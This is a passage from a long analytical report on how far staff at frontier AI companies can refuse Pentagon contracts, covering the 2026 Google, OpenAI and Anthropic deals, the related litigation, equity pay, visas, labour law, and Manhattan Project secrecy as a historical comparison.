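| Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | Prohibited | Mass surveillance prohibited | Anthropic controls them |
| OpenAI | Company says the deal rules them out, critics see loopholes | Apparent guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance | No duty to change them in the published text |
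| Google | "Should not be used for", without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used for" | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

Lawyers call Google's limits unenforceable because "should not" creates no duty. Google has no right to veto a use, so it would have no remedy if the Pentagon ignored the wording. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He added that less of OpenAI's contract was public than of Google's, so OpenAI's assurances might be weaker than they look.

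The word "lawful" also rules out less than it seems to. American agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it. Legal experts told Nolan that this would amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on a classified network. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the deal, points out in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google now says it weighs benefits against harms, but can't do so for uses it doesn't know about. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought Gemini was still too large and slow to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later models.

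### The label in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in a first ruling on 26 March. On 27 August she set aside the label based on one of the laws. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

The appeals court in Washington, which has jurisdiction over the other label, declined to suspend it on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the law covers the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to deny its use. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on a model "trapped in amber".

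This reasoning also affects other AI companies, because it treats a developer's ability to train a model to decline requests as a possible security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors more uncertain.

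On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The second label stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

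### Lobbying from inside Google

Turner's essay, published in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how employees tried to stop Google's deal. He had concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because each AI team depends on a few people who are hard to replace. He also thought Google could easily break a large coalition by offering its senior members bonuses of, say, $15 million to stay. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that quitting could achieve anything.

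So Turner set out to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. On 26 February Turner posted a call to "stand strong with Anthropic" in DeepMind's discussion channel, then wrote privately to the more than 125 colleagues who had marked it with a heart. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act.

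In March Dean and other Google and OpenAI employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner then had lunch with Dean on 17 March, hoping that he would threaten to leave if Google signed the deal. Turner had also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal to bar Google's customers from targeting people without human control and from profiling them indiscriminately. A review body under the chief scientist would have checked contracts and reported to the AI staff whenever executives overrode its advice. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy managers, who Turner says never told him what they thought of it. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not sign such a deal.

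Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean may have pressed Pichai privately and failed. Either way, nobody has shown that a star researcher could have stopped the deal. The Google case therefore leaves Bahat's claim about the power of scarce AI staff untested.

The campaign may have delayed Google's deal with the Pentagon, which came two months after OpenAI's. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from a military contract in 2018 and its researchers had now signed the brief for Anthropic. Turner also credits an internal ethics review with stopping Google's bid for a drone contract, so its staff and managers could still turn down work with an obvious military purpose.

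### The resignations

In June René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, began working out his notice, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". When Turner published his essay, he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. Dean resigned on 5 August, the day Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Turner has since praised Dean for honouring his pledge, but noted that no public information ties the departure to the Pentagon. Employees blamed DeepMind's troubles that summer on delayed models, the loss of senior people and a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

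Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. She had joined to work on electricity grids. She stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Three people are known to have left over the contract, compared with about a dozen over Maven, and Google kept the contract. Liguori also put pressure on the company by publishing her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company is now looking to amend that clause, including for existing staff.

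### The union request in London

On 5 May DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They would be the first union at a frontier AI company. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of the CWU members who voted backed the request. Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted. The workers wanted Google to:

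- stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries
- restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance
- set up an independent ethics body
- let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds

They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini.

Months of talks failed. A CWU official said managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that can order a recognition ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people. Google had not recognised the unions by 1 December, when Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the organisers, wrote that staff would vote soon.

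Even a union that won the ballot might not get a say over military work. Employees told Steinhorn that Google's lawyers think staff can bargain over things like hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. An individual right to refuse would be easier for Google to grant, but it would stop a project only if nearly everyone who could do the work refused.

Liguori argues that Google could not withstand a strike because Gemini needs continuous maintenance, though she told Steinhorn that a strike was not close. A strike would slow work on the next version of Gemini and might leave faults in the public service unrepaired. The Pentagon's own copy would keep running, so the strikers would have to hurt Google enough that it gave up the contract, or hold out until the military badly needed an update.

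### Why 2018 did not repeat itself

OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, which helped Google's managers defend the deal. Their acceptance also meant that the Pentagon would have lost little if Google had refused, so a refusal would not have constrained the government. The presence of rivals does less to explain why Google held firm against its staff, because the Pentagon had other suppliers in 2018 too, and Google still let the Maven contract lapse.

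The contract's value explains even less. Google's deal might be worth the same $200 million as Anthropic's, but TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* puts Alphabet's quarterly revenue at $109.9 billion, more than 500 times as much. Google had more at stake in everything else it sells to the government or needs from it. Turner mentions its antitrust cases.

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, believes layoffs have weakened employees. The evidence for this is mixed. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition demanding protection from layoffs, over four times as many as had signed the Pentagon letter. Fear of losing their jobs did not stop them from doing so. But DeepMind's staff led the protest, and according to Steinhorn, DeepMind has not laid anyone off for years. Job insecurity may have kept people in other divisions from threatening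 to quit, which is far riskier than signing a letter.

Laura Nolan also blames the closing of Google's internal forums after Maven. Turner still gathered 250 names through one DeepMind channel, and the layoff petition grew larger than the one against Maven. But the DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some staff never heard about the Pentagon letter because there was no internal communication about it. The closures may have contributed to that and left the campaign with fewer signatures, though more signatures might not have changed the result.

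Google never told its staff that it was negotiating the 2026 contract, or that it had signed it. It had not told most of them about Maven either, and they learned of both from leaks. But they could do less about the 2026 contract once they knew. They found out about Maven a year before the contract ran out, so Google could end it by not renewing it. In late February 2026 the press reported that Google was close to a deal, so employees who followed the news had two months to object, and secrecy alone can't explain why they failed. But the open letter to Pichai came out only hours before the signing, and after that protesters were asking Google to break a new agreement. Maven also had a purpose that people could picture, while the 2026 contract allows "any lawful purpose", which gives them nothing specific to object to.

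The threat of punishment fits the timing best. The Pentagon did not blacklist Google for leaving Maven. By April 2026 Google's managers had seen what happened to Anthropic, and they signed 19 days after the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's label. But the threat can't be the whole explanation, since Google's leaders already wanted military work and had dropped the company's weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before Hegseth's ultimatum. The threat gave them another reason to sign and an argument to use with their staff.

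The difference in what Google needed from its engineers seems to matter at least as much. In 2018 a few engineers refused to build the air gap that Google needed for classified work. No similar refusal has been reported in 2026. By then Google could sell a model that already existed, so its employees had little left to withhold except their future work.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

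The Pentagon holds that elected governments and the law should settle this, not a supplier's executives or staff. After an Anthropic executive questioned how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, Under Secretary Emil Michael also wrote that he doubted whether the company would keep its software running. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking on critical military work and then reserving control over lawful uses.

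This view has considerable merit. Nobody elected Google's engineers, and a workforce that could block a surveillance programme could also block weapons that voters wanted for defending an ally. Hassabis makes a related argument that AI companies have to work with governments for democratic values to prevail.

But the argument depends on the law being adequate and on someone outside the government being able to enforce it. The law on data brokers does not yet account for AI. The Pentagon also decides, at least at first, what is lawful. Turner cites its attacks on boats off Venezuela, which it called legal and which had killed more than 150 people by February. A ruler escaping the control of courts and legislatures would also insist on "any lawful use" and have his own lawyers interpret it.

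The case for elected control also supports the Pentagon's freedom to switch suppliers more clearly than it supports the label. Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from OpenAI. Henderson argued that Congress did not mean the law to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break, because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

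### Staff or founders?

Anthropic's refusal looks mainly like a decision by its leaders. Amodei met Hegseth, and the company gave its answer two days later. In Bot Mutiny's summary, the court's account describes executives and contract terms and gives no role to a staff petition or a threatened walkout.

Staff can influence such a decision without doing anything, if executives expect them to leave over it. Anthropic's researchers could easily find jobs at rival companies, and many presumably joined because of its stated principles, so the company could have lost some of them by accepting Hegseth's terms. There is no direct evidence that this swayed Amodei. A DeepMind employee described Anthropic's staff to Steinhorn as "Dario-pilled", meaning unusually devoted to their founder, which suggests that they would have supported him whatever he decided. The same person said that some of them were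 now interested in organising, partly because they feared that changes in how the company is governed would centralise power.

OpenAI is a useful comparison. Its executives knew what staff could do, because staff had forced the board to take Altman back in 2023. Staff objected to the Pentagon deal too. Altman signed it first and made concessions afterwards. Both companies had scarce and outspoken researchers, and the clearest difference was what their leaders were willing to risk.

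Anthropic's leaders could refuse within two days, without a petition or a union, because they controlled the contract. Leaders can refuse faster than staff, but their refusal depends on a handful of people who may change their minds or lose their posts. By May, six other companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the military short of AI for long.

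## Do pay, visas and weak unions keep AI engineers from acting together?

Engineers at frontier AI companies can usually leave an employer whose contracts they object to, but staying and refusing together is much harder. Unlike executives, they have to persuade enough colleagues to accept losses that may include shares worth millions of dollars and the right to live in the country. Few have a union, and labour law gives them little protection when the dispute is about what the company sells.

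### Equity pay

Frontier AI staff receive much of their income as shares or share options that become theirs gradually as they work for the company, a process called vesting. In a common arrangement, a quarter of a new employee's four-year grant vests after one year and the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Employees who resign or are dismissed normally keep the vested part and lose the rest. Those with options often have only 90 days after leaving to buy their vested shares, and may need a large sum to pay for the shares and the tax.

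OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, as Ingham reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). The average a year earlier was £1.1 million. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian article, puts shares at £168 million of the 2025 total and salaries at £87 million. A few very large awards may have raised the average, and staff may not have received the accounting value of their shares in cash. But the Wall Street Journal's estimate for the whole company was of the same order, about $1.5 million in shares per employee in 2025.

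Suppose an engineer joins with a four-year grant of 100,000 shares at $20 each, and the price reaches $60 after two years. Half the shares have vested by then and are worth $3 million before tax. An engineer who resigns then keeps them but gives up the other half, also worth $3 million. If the price had stayed at $20, resigning would have cost $1 million. A rising price makes resigning more expensive, but it also gives the engineer more money to live on afterward.

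New share grants keep giving employees a financial reason to stay. If a company grants someone $1 million in shares every year, and each grant vests evenly over four years, that person has between $1.5 million and $2.5 million unvested from the fourth grant onwards.

A rival that wants the engineer can replace the lost shares with a grant of its own, so moving to a competitor may cost the engineer nothing. Engineers would lose the full $3 million if they left the industry, or if they were dismissed in a way that put other employers off. Forfeited shares also go back to the company. If 150 members of a core training team each gave up $3 million, their employer would recover shares worth $450 million, more than most unions could pay from a strike fund. It could offer those shares to the people who stayed or to their replacements.

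Competition for staff has slightly reduced the pay that new recruits give up if they leave early. In 2025 OpenAI cut the wait before a recruit's first shares vest from a year to six months, then abolished it, according to press reports.

### Staff who can afford to quit

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold shares worth $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Split equally, that would be about $1.9 million for each of the roughly 7,500 people the two companies employed that spring. The real split was surely much less equal, because people who joined early hold more shares.

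Shares that Anthropic's staff received early in 2026 had probably more than tripled in value by late November. In February the company was planning to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83, and they closed at $88.91 on the 20th, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). A block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), which implies a total value of roughly $1.5 trillion at that closing price.

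Anthropic's stock market listing also weakened its hold on its staff. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Once shares trade publicly, employees can sell without permission, though newly listed companies usually make them wait some months. OpenAI's staff still depend on sales the company arranges. It bought $7 billion of their shares in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and may not list until 2027, according to Сарычева's article *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, on a Russian business site. In 2024 former OpenAI employees feared that the company would shut them out of such sales, and it promised to treat them like current staff.

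Equity pay therefore makes quitting harder for some employees than for others. The veterans with the most vested shares can best afford to quit, and they are often the hardest to replace. A recent recruit may be worth millions of dollars on paper but have very little cash.

Shareholding gives staff only a weak reason to defend a particular contract. A $200 million Pentagon deal is about a hundredth of one per cent of Anthropic's market value. Shareholding matters more when the whole company is threatened, and can even bring staff together, as the pending share sale probably did at OpenAI in 2023.

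Shares don't give staff much say over contracts either. Alphabet pays its employees in shares without votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of share for employees other than the founders, with no economic rights and votes only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) calls "specified protections". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the directors. That would make employees useful allies in a dispute over who runs the company, but they could not use those votes to cancel a contract. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, who hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

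### Visas

Many of the people who build AI in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Many of the foreign graduates have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share who depend on a temporary visa is smaller and hard to establish.

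The H-1B, the main temporary US visa for skilled workers, ties its holder to an employer. The United States issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Holders who lose their jobs normally have up to 60 days to find another employer who will file a petition, change immigration status or leave the country. Spouses and children on dependent visas face the same deadline. But holders who change employers do not need a new place in the quota, and can start work as soon as the new employer files.

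A researcher whom several companies want can probably find another job within 60 days. An engineer may not be able to if the press has just named them as a protest organiser, or if they want to leave AI altogether. People waiting for permanent residence have more to lose, particularly Indians, who can wait decades for it.

No published survey seems to test whether visas or unvested shares make AI engineers less willing to protest. The nearest evidence is about changing jobs. The economists Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie found in 2019 that skilled workers on temporary visas changed employers about as often as similar Americans, but less often while waiting for permanent residence. This suggests that a visa alone does not trap people in their jobs, but changing jobs is much safer than publicly opposing an employer.

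Visas also give the government a power over foreign protesters that their employers lack. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the visas of foreign students who had criticised Israel's war in Gaza. A federal judge ruled that September that the policy was unconstitutional, but an engineer on a visa could still reasonably hesitate to sign a letter against a Pentagon contract.

Some immigration rules favour strikers. A temporary worker does not lose legal status merely by joining a strike, and an employer applying to bring in H-1B workers must certify that there is no strike in the same occupation at that workplace. These rules help little if the employer can lawfully dismiss the protesters.

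The $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which President Trump introduced on 19 September 2025, has had less effect on established staff. Official guidance exempted most people changing employers within the United States. Even for a recruit from abroad, the fee would add only about 3% to the cost of a year's employment at OpenAI's London rates.

Employers did not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee in late October 2026. Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts had ruled it an unlawful tax in June and struck it down nationwide (IANS, *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump still extended the fee order on 18 September, which left employers unsure of future costs, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee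 order*. A California judge also partly blocked it on 30 September. IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026) lists appeals pending in three federal circuits, so the fee could return.

Visa holders can weaken a walkout even if they are a minority. If a quarter of a training team feels unable to leave, those people can keep the systems running and teach the replacements.

### Unions and labour law

Only about 3% of American computer and mathematical workers belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all employees. In Britain, roughly one in ten employees in the information and communication industry belongs to a union, compared with 22% of all employees. That industry also includes telephone engineers and broadcasters, so the rate among programmers is probably lower. The Alphabet Workers Union has claimed more than 1,000 members, well under 1% of Alphabet's workforce, and has no general right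 to bargain for the company's staff.

Technical staff with a union can strike, but their employer's systems may keep running. About 600 software engineers, designers and analysts at the New York Times walked out for a week in November 2024, timing the strike for the presidential election. The newspaper kept publishing election results, but the strikers won their first contract a month later. The strike was over pay and job security, which are legal grounds for a strike in the United States.

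The National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. That protection does not easily extend to protests about a product. In 1949 technicians in a contract dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes, and the station dismissed ten of them. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals in 1953, partly because the leaflets attacked the product without mentioning the labour dispute.

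AI staff can sometimes get around this by connecting the product to their own working conditions. Employees who say that military work exposes them to danger, or who demand the right to transfer away from it, have a better case than those who say only that the work is wrong.

Legal protection also depends on the method of protest. The law does not protect employees who occupy a building, or who refuse part of their work while being paid for the rest, so the engineers who refused to build Google's air gap in 2018 were relying more on their value to the company than on the law. A full strike over working conditions is lawful, but the employer may hire permanent replacements if the strike is over something like pay rather than the employer's own breach of labour law.

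Supervisors have no protection under the Act. The term covers anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, reward or assign other employees, or to direct them while being answerable for their work. Technical skill or a title such as "lead" is not enough to make someone a supervisor, but a research lead who allocates work and answers for a team's results might well be one. Most of GPT-4's core training team led part of the work, so the people who are hardest to replace may have the least legal protection if they organise.

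In Britain, a union is protected from lawsuits over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting members refuse such broadcasts.

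The DeepMind staff seeking union recognition are demanding an individual right to refuse projects. They could probably strike for that more safely than for an end to Google's military contracts.

### Contracts and whistleblower laws

Non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival for a time after they leave, are void in California, where most American frontier developers are based. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationally in 2024, but a Texas judge blocked the ban and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. In London, press reports have described DeepMind clauses lasting six months to a year, often on full pay. Because of such delays, FutureSearch, a forecasting service, lowers its estimates of how fast new AI companies will hire senior researchers. A paid year off makes it easier to resign, but harder for a group to threaten to move to a competitor immediately.

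OpenAI went further with departing employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that they risked losing vested shares unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and kept the promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days the company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. Liguori's DeepMind contract still contained a similar ban in 2026.

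In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to allow open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed gave theirs. The sample is tiny, but it suggests how much current employees feared losing their jobs.

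California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the letter. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not protect a worker who objected to a legal federal surveillance programme.

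An older California law comes closer to protecting a veto, because it forbids employers to punish anyone for refusing to take part in illegal activity. But the employee generally has to be right about the law, so refusing is a serious risk when the Pentagon's lawyers have approved the work. A federal statute also protects defence contractors' staff who tell Congress or an inspector general about abuse of authority or illegality on a contract, but not those who tell a newspaper.

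The European Union was due to extend its whistleblower protections in August 2026 to people who report breaches of its AI Act. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. None of these laws gives an engineer a general right to refuse lawful work for a government.

### Leaving without stopping the work

Engineers whose skills are scarce can avoid many of these penalties by moving to a rival, which may replace their shares, sponsor their visas and pay their legal fees. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when people can easily leave a failing organisation, those who care most about its quality may go first, leaving fewer people to press for change from inside.

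Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over disagreements about safety, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years later. According to FutureSearch, Jeff Dean has since founded a company called Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers. Google has kept its Pentagon contract without them.

OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave together in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. A group leaving over military work would need an employer that could hire them all and had not accepted the Pentagon's terms. In 2026, Anthropic was the obvious American choice.

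## Can vetting and secrecy prevent refusal?

Vetting and secrecy can prevent most refusals before anyone has to punish a refuser. Secrecy can keep engineers from learning what they might object to, and those who do know can only leave one at a time because they can't discuss it. In the 1940s the US Army employed nearly half a million people on the atomic bomb, and most of them had no idea what their work was for. Frontier AI companies have tightened secrecy since 2025, mainly against spies and rivals, but they are still far more open than the bomb project was.

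### How security measures make refusal harder

| Measure | What the employer or state does | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Checks applicants' records, contacts and loyalties | Likely objectors never join |
| Clearance | Grants access to secrets and can withdraw it | Objectors can lose their careers |
| Need-to-know access | Tells people only what their own job requires | Staff may never learn what their work is for |
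| Isolated sites | Puts the work behind a fence or in a locked room | Staff cannot compare notes with other teams or outsiders |
| Travel limits | Requires permission for journeys | Staff cannot easily meet colleagues elsewhere or take a job abroad |
| Monitoring | Reads messages and logs who opens which files | Managers can find organisers before they have many supporters |

Compartmentalization is security officers' term for dividing secret work into separate parts. Someone who only wanted to stop spies would adopt the same measures as someone who wanted to prevent refusal, so the measures can weaken workers' power to refuse even if nobody intends them to.

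### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He wanted each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how he arranged this. The FBI checked every worker, which could take weeks and sometimes involved questioning relatives and former employers. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Leading scientists wore white badges, and most knew the goal was a bomb.

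Everyone signed a pledge of silence. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles he sent to his wife.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944 and about 485,000 in all by August 1945. Life magazine guessed in 1945 that a few dozen men had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand others had known that it involved atoms. The second figure is probably too low, since Los Alamos alone had up to a couple of thousand staff, but even several thousand would have been a small fraction of the workforce. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that many workers found out from radio reports about Hiroshima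 what they had been making. Gladys Owens, who had operated uranium-separating machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, told the plant's historian, Ray Smith, in 2004 that she never knew what she had been doing.

Construction workers at Hanford, the Manhattan Project's plutonium site in Washington state, turned over at an average of 20% a month, and about three resigned for every one whom managers dismissed. Wellerstein lists eight reasons they gave for resigning: illness, moving away, another job, working conditions, sickness in the family, living conditions, military service and wages. The percentages add up to 100, so the records have no category for people who objected to the bomb. Hardly any of the workers could have objected, because they did not know about the bomb.

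Turnover among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants was 6.6% a month, or about four-fifths of the staff in a year. The plants kept working because most of the jobs were simple enough for newcomers to learn.

Groves could not run the whole project this way. Scientists complained that they needed to exchange ideas, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on weekly talks where they could. Groves allowed the talks, which took place inside a guarded fence. According to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995), he also knew that the scientists' work was crucial but that other parts of the project were too.

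### The Franck report and the Szilard petition

The strongest objections came from scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, who knew about the bomb and had time to think about it. In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned that other countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years and that America's crowded cities would be easy targets. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan.

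Franck took the report to Washington. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told Franck that Stimson was away. Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note criticising its argument. Historians are unsure whether Stimson ever read it. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main author, later said the scientists had felt surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

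Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist and a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. His first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb in the war, and 59 people signed it. Szilard softened it to attract more support. In the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites (1945), Szilard pointed out that many people condemned Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis.

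The petition also won many supporters at Oak Ridge until the army stopped it from circulating. Officers argued that it was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

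The museum counts 67 signatures at Oak Ridge. With the 70 in Chicago, that makes about one in 700 of the people then working on the project. Compartmentalization kept the number low because few people at any site knew enough to consider signing.

Groves had meanwhile looked for a way to punish Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him when they met in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, notes that any secrets Szilard passed then could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been good "to the point of brusqueness". The project's files also contain lists that mark each Chicago signer as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date they left. Dannen thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. After the war, many signers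 could not get clearance for weapons work, and others did not want to do it.

The scientists probably failed for reasons besides secrecy. The committee advising Truman on the bomb had already recommended on 1 June that he use it without warning. Four eminent scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, told the committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had no special competence in politics. The petition's signers also did not threaten to stop work. Los Alamos had tested a bomb the day before the final petition, so a strike in Chicago would have come too late.

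The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but his departure changed nothing. Six months after Hiroshima, Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* reported that the scientists had left the project "almost to a man", but the army already had its bombs. Once the bomb was no longer secret, scientists could argue in public, and their lobbying in 1945 and 1946 helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

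### Tighter secrecy at AI companies

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security after DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on copied outputs. Staff worked under a practice called "tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, for example, they could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues whom managers had admitted to the project. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers, put fingerprint locks on some rooms and blocked any internet connection it had not explicitly approved.

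Other companies made similar changes. Google DeepMind slowed the publication of research that might help competitors, and Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking in early 2025. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. It could search internal documents and messages to find employees who might have seen the information in a news story. This might cut a search from weeks to minutes, which makes it riskier for an employee to contact a journalist.

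Vetting and secrecy could weaken workers' ability to veto a project, because in most of the successful protests since 2018, staff learned about the disputed work from leaks. But AI engineers still live in ordinary cities, read the news, and meet people from rival companies. DeepMind staff were able to organise their 2026 petition through an internal channel, whereas the army halted Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge.

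Classified work comes closer to Groves's system. When OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal in February 2026, it said that engineers with security clearances would help run its models and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved. These people may see uses that their colleagues cannot, but if they thought one was wrong, they could not lawfully tell most of their company.

### What a clearance gives a government

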